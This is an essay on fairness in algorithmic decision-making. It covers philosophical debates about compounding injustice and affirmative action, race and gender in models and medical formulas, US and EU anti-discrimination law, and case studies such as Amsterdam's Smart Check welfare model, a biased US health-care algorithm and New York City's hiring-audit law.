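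Change over time can also favour fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Seamus Somerstep and others that the effects of decisions can remove the conflict between common fairness metrics. This fits Chouldechova's formula, because the conflict depends on unequal base rates, and a policy that helps the worse-off group may bring those rates closer together. The result gives some support to Sahlgren's transitional approach, which lets an office accept unequal error rates while it works on their cause.

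### How the errors fall

Equalised odds and similar criteria are odd descriptions of an ideal. A perfect benefits office would flag no correct claims, rather than wrongly flagging equal shares of them from North and South. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* proposes that a theory of distributive justice states what each person should get, while fairness criteria concern how the inevitable departures from that ideal are spread over groups.

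The paper illustrates the difference with an exam. Suppose 30 students all deserve a B, and a prejudiced teacher gives a C to the three who belong to a minority. The class's grades are close to the ideal, since 27 of the 30 are right, but every mistake falls on the same group. Conversely, a bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan favours no group but refuses half of the people who would have repaid. So an auditor needs to check both how far the results are from the ideal and which groups the errors fall on.

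This also applies to theories that do not aim at equality. Suppose two equally talented groups have three workers each, and the six workers earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. Under a rule that considers only the lowest wage, it does not matter who earns which wage. But if one group has the three lowest wages, something has probably gone wrong that we would not suspect if the groups were mixed. The paper suggests checking whether members of each group are equally likely to be among the worst-off 5%. For a theory on which everyone should have enough, the check would be whether the same share of each group falls short.

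The two checks can give different results. Suppose the benefits office improves its model for South only, so that it flags 40 correct claims there instead of 80, while North's figures stay the same. The system is closer to the ideal, and nobody is worse off. But the remaining errors are less evenly spread, since a correct claim from North is now four and a half times as likely to be flagged as one from South. The paper treats the balance between the two checks as a moral question. One option it mentions, modelled on the priority Rawls gives to fair opportunity, is to require fairness between groups first and then choose the best of the remaining systems. If fairness means equal error rates, this option would rule out the improved model, which is hard to justify to the 40 people in South who would be wrongly flagged without it.

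Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell propose guaranteeing every group a minimum standard instead of demanding equality. The office might decide that no district's false positive rate may exceed 10%. It could then use the better model in South immediately, but it would still have to halve the rate in North. This rule seems more sensible here, provided the limit is strict enough to give the office a reason to lower the rate in North.

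Barrett's objection has little force against this proposal, because the office does not need to imagine a perfectly just society to tell that a correct claim should not have been flagged. But the proposal depends on a prior view of what each person should get, which is much harder to settle in lending. If the ideal is that everyone who can repay gets a loan, then refusing someone who cannot repay does not depart from it, even if she is poor because banks refused to lend to her parents on account of their race.

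## Whether a decision-maker should correct for injustice that others caused

The bank that refuses this woman a loan may never have refused anybody because of race. It did not turn her parents away or set their wages. It still has to decide whether her history should affect how it treats her. Employers face the same decision when bad schools have left some applicants without the skills a job requires.

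### Fair shares and slack

In *The demands of beneficence* (1993), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy proposed that a principle requiring people to do good should not become more demanding as fewer people follow it. He regards helping people as a collective task, in which nobody has to do more than they would have to if everyone joined in. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he argued that the real problem with utilitarianism, which requires everyone to produce as much good as they can, is that it is unfair to those who comply when others do not.

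Suppose 1,000 young people leave a town's bad schools without basic skills, and a course costing 5,000 per person would teach them those skills. Fifty similar employers could split the cost equally, each paying 100,000 for 20 places. If forty of them refuse, Murphy's principle lets the other ten stop at 20 places each, and 800 people get no training. If the ten must also cover the shares of those who refused, each has to pay 500,000 for 100 places.

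It isn't obvious how much compliance to assume when calculating a fair share. If the schools had always been good, nobody would need the course, and the employers would owe nothing. The figure of 20 places is based on the assumption that all the employers start complying now. It also leaves out the education authority, which ran the schools and arguably should pay for everything.

A blog post, *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), objects that people in desperate need should not have to suffer for other people's failures either, and that they suffer much more than the helpers would. In an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, two boats each carry enough life jackets to save a whole group of struggling swimmers, but one leaves without helping. If the other crew owes only its fair share, it is permitted to save only half of the swimmers and let the rest drown, which hardly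 anyone would accept.

*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* partly agrees with both sides. It argues that we must take up the slack, but that those who leave it wrong both the people they fail to help and the people who have to help in their place. The second wrong is the "burden dumping" of the title. Murphy's view also has defenders. *The limits of nonideal duties* argues that fair shares, properly understood, can require as much help for third parties as a duty to take up the slack does, and that people who believe in such a duty tend not to explain its limits.

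That last point matters more for employers than for boats. The second crew can save everyone in an afternoon with little sacrifice, but the schools will produce another 1,000 badly taught leavers next year. It seems reasonable to ask the ten employers for more than 20 places, but unreasonable to ask for as many as are needed. The idea of burden dumping suggests they can also demand that the others pay. Since 2017 Britain has charged large employers a levy of 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million to fund apprenticeships, so a firm that trains nobody still contributes.

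### Adding to an injustice

Murphy's principle concerns how much an employer must do to help. But an employer who rejects a badly taught applicant does more than fail to help her, because the rejection adds to the disadvantages her schooling has caused.

The American law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (2020, final version 2023) that we have a reason not to do something if it would compound an earlier injustice. On her account, an action compounds an injustice only if the person acting takes the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for the action, and the action makes the harm worse or more lasting.

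Hellman's clearest example is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse who wants life insurance. Abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, so an insurer that prices by risk will charge her more, and the abuse then costs her money as well. Aliyah's case is less direct. Her schools were poor because the government distributed money unjustly, and an employer turns her down because she lacks the skills. The employer does not care where she went to school, but Hellman thinks it still bears some responsibility for deepening the injustice, since it chose its hiring criteria knowing that some people lack skills because of such injustice.

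Hellman distinguishes injustice that makes data false, as when sexist managers give good female employees poor reviews, from injustice whose effects the data show correctly. An employer can address the first kind by measuring performance more accurately. Aliyah's case is of the second kind because she does lack the skills, so a more accurate model would reject her more reliably.

Looking for other predictors is not enough either. Hellman imagines Darnell, whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. If a lender replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status, discrimination may have affected all three as well. She accepts that machine learning could find predictors less affected by injustice, but only if developers design it to look for them.

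Hellman's reason can be outweighed. For example, someone may leave an abusive partner even if he is abusive because he suffered abuse himself. In hiring and lending, Hellman thinks the reason may help only people who fall just short of the standard, but she thinks it is decisive in Amy's case. Some invented figures illustrate a possible explanation. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, of whom 980 cost it an average of 200 a year and 20 are abused women who cost it an average of 600. It can cover its costs by charging everyone 208. The other customers would hardly notice the extra 8, but a rival could attract them by charging 200 and refusing to insure abused women. Hellman therefore thinks a law may be needed to make all insurers behave alike. According to a legal survey she cites, forty-two American states had at least some such protection.

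Hellman also considers whether an employer can know that injustice caused a particular applicant's lack of skills. An employer usually can't, but people often have to act on the best evidence they have, and she says the reason is weaker when injustice is less likely to be the cause.

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding injustice is a separate wrong. Suppose a prison gives early release to people who do well on a personality test that predicts violence. One prisoner does badly, but would have done better if nobody had abused him as a child. The prison considers only the risk of violence, and the test would be just as useful in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the prison owes this man what it owes anyone else who is as badly off, as dangerous and as responsible for his situation. An insurer that uses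 the fact of abuse itself is different, because doing so can look like treating abuse as acceptable.

Eidelson's own objection to such selection concerns its future effects. When inequality follows race or sex, employers start to treat race or sex as a clue to people's skills. Those who expect rejection then have less reason to acquire the skills, which makes the clue more accurate. Selecting the best candidates keeps this going even if every prediction is correct. Real predictions make it worse, because people from a disadvantaged group who would do well tend to have less in common with other high performers, so they are even rarer among the predicted best than among the actual best. Eidelson says the case for breaking up this pattern would be just as strong if it had arisen innocently. The same concern can also favour strict criteria, for instance if easier mortgages would leave many black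 borrowers bankrupt.

Hellman replied that she and Eidelson may have different intuitions. Eidelson seems right that an employer who tests for skill has not expressed any view about the schools by doing so. But his main argument helps Aliyah only if she belongs to a group whose disadvantage forms a pattern, while Hellman's principle covers both her and a white applicant from the same classroom. Under Eidelson's account, the white applicant would have to rely on a weaker principle that Eidelson also accepts, that we should avoid adding to the burdens of people who are already badly off through no fault of their own.

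### Evidence that would be worthless in a just society

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) object instead that Hellman's principle condemns too much. They compare two systems that tell the police where to go. One predicts crime from past crime figures, and the other uses cameras spread evenly over a city and sends officers to a violent crime that someone has just reported. Both send more police to poor minority neighbourhoods, where innocent residents then face more stops and searches. This adds to the harm of the segregation and neglect that made crime more common there, yet the camera system seems less unfair.

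Loi and colleagues explain the difference by asking whether the evidence would still be informative if the injustice had never happened. Camera footage of an assault would be informative in any society. Past crime figures for a neighbourhood predict future crime largely because segregation led to poor schools, few jobs and concentrated poverty, and without those causes they would probably not predict it. To apply the test, one identifies what makes the evidence informative and checks whether that mechanism is part of an injustice. If it is, one imagines a similar world without the injustice. Crime figures for a busy railway station pass the test because crowds attract pickpockets in just societies too.

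Evidence that fails the test can still be used. Loi and colleagues say that failure calls for more caution about using the evidence to impose burdens, and strengthens the case for using it to help. Suppose patients with unstable housing do badly on a scarce drug because they miss appointments or have nowhere to store it. A hospital should not refuse them the drug for that reason, but it has good reason to offer them transport and a fridge. If diabetes makes the drug work less well in the body, transport would not help, and the evidence passes the test even when poverty caused the diabetes.

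The same reasoning applies to the benefits office if North has more errors because its advice centre closed. In that case, the fact that a claim comes from North is a good reason to send an adviser but a poor reason to suspend a payment.

One objection is that nobody can imagine a society without segregation and keep the rest fixed, because segregation has affected everything. Loi and colleagues answer that it has not affected how a camera lens works or how the body breaks down a drug. Another objection is that claims about such a society are guesswork. Loi and colleagues reply that reasonable confidence is enough, and that we can easily see that witnesses would still report crimes, while a postcode would probably stop predicting who repays a loan.

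A harder problem is that applying the test requires a theory of justice to determine which mechanisms are unjust. Income predicts whether people repay loans. Rawls allows unequal incomes if they benefit the worst-off, so in his just society income would probably still predict repayment, and a lender could use it. If justice requires equal incomes, using income fails the test. Ideal theory therefore has a role, though a smaller one than Rawls had in mind, because a lender has to imagine only the absence of particular injustices, not a perfect society.

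The test also requires less of Aliyah's employer than Hellman does. Someone who can't do the arithmetic for a job would do it badly in a just society too, so the employer may use a sound arithmetic test. The employer may not use the name of her school, because it would reveal little about a pupil's skills if all schools were equally good. This protects pupils who did well at bad schools, but it does nothing for those who didn't learn arithmetic because their schools were bad, and they are the people Hellman was worried about.

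### If a just society would ignore race

Besides asking about schools, postcodes and housing, the decision-maker could consider race or sex directly, either as a rough sign of who has suffered injustice or to break up the pattern that worries Eidelson. Many people think a just society would ignore race, and conclude that institutions should ignore it now.

Anderson, who wants theorists to start from present complaints and their causes, rejects this inference. If society were already just, a race-conscious policy would have nothing to correct. But as Fazelpour and Lipton summarise her argument, it is far from clear that race-blind policies would produce a race-blind society where people have long treated each other differently by race.

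Anderson defends affirmative action mainly as a way to integrate institutions and so remove the continuing causes of racial injustice, rather than as compensation. She points out that money would be better compensation, since a university place goes to someone who is already doing fairly well.

Her argument defeats one case for colour-blindness, but a better case starts from present conditions. Officials have often used race to do harm, and a flat ban is easier to enforce than a rule that permits only good uses, because courts don't have to judge officials' reasons. Race is also a crude indicator of who has suffered. Eidelson mentions a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa who has experienced little racial injustice. A scheme for black applicants would include her but exclude Aliyah's white classmate. An employer concerned about bad schools can ask about schooling directly. Classifying people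 by race may also lead them to keep thinking in racial terms.

Correcting for an injustice can take a place from an applicant who did not cause it. Moen (2022), in *Ideal Theory and Its Fairness Role*, argues that the ideal of a just society limits what institutions may do to people in an unjust one. If someone has complied with the rules and did not cause an injustice, institutions may not repair it by taking away an opportunity he would have had in a just society. Moen cites Robert Taylor, who applied a limit of this kind to affirmative action in 2009. Taylor concluded that a follower of Rawls can support monitoring how institutions treat disadvantaged groups, and training, mentoring and funding their members, but not quotas. Moen accepts that there are good reasons to restrict this protection.

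However, the limit protects only the opportunities that a person would have had in a just society. Suppose ten well-taught and ten badly taught people, all equally talented, apply for one job. At present, each well-taught applicant has a one in ten chance and the others have no real chance. If all the schools had been good, everyone's chance would have been one in twenty. A policy that gave the badly taught applicants half of the chances would leave each well-taught applicant with the same one in twenty chance as under just conditions. So Moen's principle permits more than Taylor allows, at least where we can estimate how much of an advantage came from injustice. Often we can't, and a fixed quota could easily overcorrect.

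Accepting Rawls's ideal does not commit a philosopher to colour-blind policy. Matthew Adams, for example, has defended part of Rawls's ideal theory, and in a 2021 article he defended affirmative action on grounds of fairness.

In 1996 California voters barred the state's public universities from considering race in admissions. The economist Zachary Bleemer compared applicants from before and after the ban. He found that after it, black, Hispanic and Native American applicants went to less selective universities, finished fewer degrees and earned about 5% less a year between the ages of 24 and 34, with the loss of earnings mainly among Hispanic applicants. His estimates also suggest that the old policy had helped these applicants more than it had harmed the white and Asian applicants who narrowly missed a place. This is some evidence against the hope that ending the policy would do little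 harm to its intended beneficiaries, but it doesn't address the objection that the applicants who missed a place had a right to it.

### A model that could not see gender

Computer scientists have tried to avoid the choice between noticing a trait, such as sex or race, and ignoring it. In one family of methods, developers use the trait while training a model to push it towards equal results, but the finished model does not take it as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) tested how well this works in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*

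The researchers had records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large American university over eleven years. The university had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so the researchers introduced bias by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They trained models on half of the records and tested them on the rest.

An ordinary model that was not given applicants' gender admitted women at 71.4% of the rate for men. The method raised this to 77.6% at best. Both figures are well short of parity, although Fazelpour and Lipton later described the admissions model as reaching it. The model had little information about gender, because the applicants' countries, interests and test scores predicted it only slightly better than chance. It tended to promote applicants whose data resembled women's and demote those whose data resembled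 men's. Of the 43 applicants it newly rejected, five were women.

Lipton and colleagues then used gender openly in the decision, setting a lower cut-off for women. At the same accuracy as the gender-blind method, this raised the ratio only to 78.3%. But with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy, women's admission rate rose to about 100% of men's, which the gender-blind method never achieved. They also proved that separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to reach any chosen ratio. To admit more women with the least loss of accuracy, a university should take the rejected women who came closest to the cut-off, and a model without data on gender can only estimate which applicants those are.

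Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants. On average, the men had more work experience and the women had longer hair. The gender-blind method made the hiring rates nearly equal by favoring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than twelve years' experience and hired some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have got them the job.

The admissions test used one method and an artificial bias, and the harm it found was small, affecting five women out of some 4,500 test applicants. But the proof is more general. If an institution has decided to bring two groups closer together, hiding the trait from the model makes the result less accurate and puts some of the burden on members of the group it wants to help. Whether the institution should have that aim is a separate question. Lipton and colleagues note that treating the groups differently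 may correct for past discrimination in some settings and be a form of discrimination in others.

### Race in the kidney formula

American medicine, by contrast, removed race from a formula that had used it for years. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. In studies, black participants had more creatinine on average than others with the same kidney function. A widely used formula from 2009 therefore multiplied the result for black patients by 1.159, which made their kidneys appear healthier.

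This affected who could get a transplant. An adult in the United States can start building up waiting time when the estimate falls to 20 or when dialysis begins, and a longer wait gives a patient higher priority. With the multiplier, a black patient's unadjusted estimate had to fall to about 17.3 before the adjusted estimate reached 20. If the unadjusted estimate was falling by two points a year, the patient would start building up waiting time about sixteen months later than a white patient with the same blood test results.

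In 2021 a task force of the country's two main kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. Lesley Inker and colleagues had tested it against direct measurements of kidney function in about 4,000 people. The old formula overestimated black patients' function by 3.7 points at the median and other patients' by 0.5. The new one underestimated black patients' function by 3.6 points and overestimated other patients' by 3.9. Removing race therefore reversed the direction of the error for black patients and made it larger for everyone else. A lower estimate helps a patient get on the transplant list, but it can lead doctors to withhold a drug or reduce the dose. Inker and colleagues found that a formula using a second substance in the blood, cystatin C, was more accurate and did not use race.

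The national transplant network banned the old adjustment in 2022, but many black patients had already lost waiting time because of it. From January 2023 the network required hospitals to find these patients and correct their starting dates. By March 2024 more than 14,300 black patients had gained waiting time, two years on average, according to the Associated Press.

A strictly colour-blind institution could have made the first change but not the second, because the hospitals had to know which patients were black to find out whom the multiplier had delayed. The correction did not add any kidneys, so other patients moved down the list. They had done nothing wrong, but they had been ahead partly because of the multiplier, like the well-taught applicants whose rivals went to bad schools. The case for correction is simpler here than in hiring, because the transplant system was undoing the effect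 of its own rule and hospitals could calculate from old blood tests how much time each patient had lost. No employer can work out from Aliyah's file what job she would have had if her schools had been good.

### What the law permits

American law rules out the method that worked best in the admissions experiment, at least in hiring. In 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven had broken the law by discarding the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few black candidates had done well. An employer who fears that a test is unfair is safer changing it before anyone takes it. Lipton and colleagues point out that training a model to be fair without giving it the protected trait as an input fits this ruling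 quite well.

In 2023, the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, taking away most of the freedom universities still had to consider race. They may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, provided they treat her as an individual. That leaves room for something like Hellman's principle, since a university can give weight to an injustice that an applicant describes. This would be hard to do with a model that scores thousands of applicants from a table of figures.

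A separate body of American law, on disparate impact, deals with practices that treat everyone alike but exclude one group more than another without good enough reason. Hellman thinks some such law is justified because it makes employers show a business need for criteria that may compound injustice, and Eidelson thinks so because it breaks up patterned inequality. In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told its staff to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

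An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still sue employers over disparate impact. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled out such private suits under the law on federally funded programmes, so the government's retreat leaves a much larger gap there. Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits.

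An American employer that wants to correct for bad schools can still train people, recruit in more places, and drop requirements that the job doesn't need. It is less clear whether the employer may choose race-neutral criteria to change the racial mix of the people it hires. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia high school's new admissions policy, which ignored race but reserved places for pupils from every middle school in the area, and the Supreme Court later declined to review the case. But in July 2025 the Justice Department warned recipients of federal money that choosing neutral criteria as proxies for race could be unlawful.

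European law gives employers slightly more room, at least on sex. The European Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in 1995, but two years later it accepted one that allowed exceptions in favour of individual men. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred women who were less qualified than the men they competed with. Hellman expects her principle to work in practice much like a preference between equally qualified candidates, though she would sometimes let it help a candidate who is slightly behind.

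EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process information about ethnicity, health or religion, which makes it hard to find out whether a system treats an ethnic group badly. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, process this information when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial data, would not work. They must also limit who can see the information, keep it from other organisations and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Sex is not on the list of specially protected data, so developers do not need this exception to check whether a system treats men and women differently.

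The permission covers checking and repairing a system, but it does not let a bank set a different cut-off for each ethnic group. It therefore suits methods like the one Lipton and colleagues criticised, in which developers use the trait during training and then withhold it from the finished model's inputs. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a version of this in May 2026, but kept the condition that the processing must be strictly necessary.

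## Whether fairness criteria have worked in institutions as they are

Amsterdam has tried the kind of method that Lipton and colleagues criticised. The city built a model called Smart Check to screen welfare applications. It used applicants' nationality during training to make the model fairer, but withheld nationality from the finished model. The city also gave journalists the code and detailed results, which few institutions do.

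### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reviews the application and can send it to the city's investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. According to figures a city adviser gave for Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The investigations can also delay payments that people badly need.

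The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the initial screening of applications from caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those investigations and save €2.4 million a year. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes.

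As its fairness criterion, the city chose an equal false positive share, meaning that the model should wrongly flag the same proportion of all applicants in each group. The false positive rate, which equalised odds uses, is different because it counts only applicants whose applications were sound. The officials reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden, and that no group should bear more of it than another. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists who analysed the city's data give these results for the first version of the model:

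| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, in the second row, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. The false positive rate was 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants. On the last measure, Dutch applicants did worse because a larger share of the flags against them were mistaken.

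The city's criterion is also weaker than it sounds. The figures imply that, according to the city's records, 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data set and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants deserved investigation. Even if the developers had brought the non-Dutch share in the second row down to 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants with sound applications, compared with 26% of the Dutch ones. The criterion therefore allows a model to flag a larger share of the applicants with sound applications in a group where more applicants make errors.

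In May 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications. Staff re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also examined its caseworkers' decisions and found that women and Dutch nationals did worse in those decisions.

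The developers responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others in training. Suppose the records cover 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators found errors in 45 of the Western cases and 60 of the non-Western ones. If each non-Western case with errors counts as 0.875 of a case, and each one without errors as about 1.19, the weighted number of non-Western cases with errors falls to 52.5. Giving more weight to Western cases with errors, and less to those without, raises the Western number to 52.5 as well. The model is then less likely to treat traits that are common among non-Western applicants as signs of error. Reweighting makes the base rates equal only in the training data, whereas the imaginary benefits office made its actual base rates equal by simplifying a form.

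It worked on the old applications. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the developers had not tried to correct any other gap, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The gap in the share of mistaken flags also grew, as expected from the conflict between criteria.

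Between June and August 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at identifying the applications that deserved one.

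Lighthouse Reports suspects that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but a cut-off that was too low would not explain why the bias changed direction.

Chance may explain part of that. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 96 of the 800 men and 117 of the 800 women, or 22% more women than men. If the model treated both sexes alike, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in eight. A pilot of this size can show that a model flags too many people, but it is a weak test of whether the model treats two groups equally.

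In November 2023 the city official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot. By then Amsterdam had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another year of testing but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating.

The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had opposed the model since the city presented its plan in autumn 2021. The council's criticism led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using the algorithm was disproportionate. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind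 the cost of living, endless paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants, none of which would have improved if the model had flagged every group equally.

A defender of ideal criteria can point out that the city used its standard of equal burdens to find unequal treatment by its own model twice and by its caseworkers once. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the journalists that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. So the criterion was useful for judging decisions, but it failed as a specification for the model, because the developers met it on old data and then failed to meet it on new applicants. No fairness criterion could have made the model worth using, since it led to more investigations and was hardly better at choosing whom to investigate.

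Fazelpour and Lipton's criticism fits the council's complaint better. The city looked for unfairness in the model's output, while the council objected to the system of suspicion the model would serve. Most of the failure seems to come from the data, which came from people the city had already chosen to investigate, and from the decision to automate a search for something few applicants had done.

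Stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, were also biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Sen would ask whether the model or the caseworkers were worse, and it is not clear that anyone can say. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare their judgements with the model's. But the Pulitzer Center feature, from the same investigation, describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. Either way, the city had reason to stop, since switching to the model was only worthwhile if it brought some improvement.

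### A health-care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described an American algorithm that met a fairness criterion but was still badly unfair (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, *Science*). Hospitals and insurers used the software to choose patients for programmes that give people with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. By industry estimates, health-care organisations applied such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

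The researchers had records of 6,079 black patients and 43,539 white patients at one large teaching hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, without using race as an input. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others with fairly high scores.

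The score was calibrated as a forecast of cost, since black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same health care costs. But the black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

This happened because Americans' health care costs depend on how easily they can get care as well as on how ill they are. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Suppose two people have the same five illnesses, but one sees several specialists and costs $12,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work for appointments and costs $8,000. A perfect forecast of cost would rank the second person lower. If Y = 1 means "will be expensive", that forecast would still satisfy equalised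 odds and predictive parity. Both criteria compare predictions with Y, so a forecast can meet them even when Y is the wrong thing to predict.

To measure the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

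The researchers also trained new models on the same hospital's data to predict different outcomes. When a model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% were black. When it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses, 26.7% were. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Among patients with the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients. After the manufacturer changed the target to a mixture of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

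Within days of publication, New York State's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, and demanded that the company show it was not discriminatory or stop using it. In 2024 the federal government issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools. The experiments with new targets showed who would be selected for extra care, but they did not show whether anyone became healthier as a result.

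This case supports beginning with a principle. To call the algorithm unfair, one has to think that extra care should go to the patients who need it most, and nobody could see the problem in the statistics until somebody asked what the programme was for. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp's procedure starts with that question. But the principle is modest, the hospital presumably held it already, and nobody needed a picture of a perfectly just health system to apply it. The researchers had to find out how money flows through the present system, which is the kind of inquiry Anderson recommends.

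But they could not have begun with a complaint, because patients rarely learn that a hospital has passed them over for a programme they had never heard of. Like the widows near Calcutta, these patients would have appeared content.

The failure came from the choice of which outcome to predict. The institutions were partly responsible, because insurers and hospitals had bought a tool to control costs and then relied on it to measure need. The decision to automate is harder to blame, because doctors could enrol patients whom the software had ranked lower, yet they corrected only a small part of the gap, less than was corrected by changing the predicted outcome.

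### New York City's hiring audits

Obermeyer and colleagues were able to make their discovery because a hospital gave them its records. New York City tried to make checks on hiring tools routine through Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool.

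The audits test for disparate impact by sex, race and ethnicity, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains. An auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects people from each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. If the tool selects 30% of the men and 24% of the women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

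*Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, stresses that the audits measure one kind of bias against a narrow set of groups, so they do not cover age or disability. The ratios also do not show whether the tool selects people who can do the job.

An audit may also cover other employers' applicants, because the city's rules let auditors pool data from several firms that use the same tool. Suppose the tool selects half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women who apply to one firm. At a smaller firm, it selects half of the 200 men but only a quarter of the 200 women. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.5 at the smaller firm but 0.92 in the pooled data.

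Few employers have published audits or notices. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, students searched the websites of 391 employers for them, spending up to half an hour on each. Of these employers, 267 had open jobs in the city's jurisdiction, and the students found 14 audits and 12 notices among those 267. By early November 2024, sixteen months after enforcement began, about 116 audits were public in total.

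These figures do not show that the other 253 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some gave them up because of the law. Others use them but can say that the law does not apply, since it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgement. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, by employment lawyers at Fisher Phillips, notes that the law does not cover an employer that keeps people in the predominant role. Someone who finds no audit on an employer's website cannot tell which explanation is true.

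Most of the audits the students found reported ratios above the usual warning level. That is weak evidence that hiring tools are fair, because an employer with poor figures has more reason to decide that the law does not cover it.

In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, mention one caller who was told to complain to the employer. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. All 32 had already published audits, so the review could not have caught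 an employer that had failed to publish a required one.

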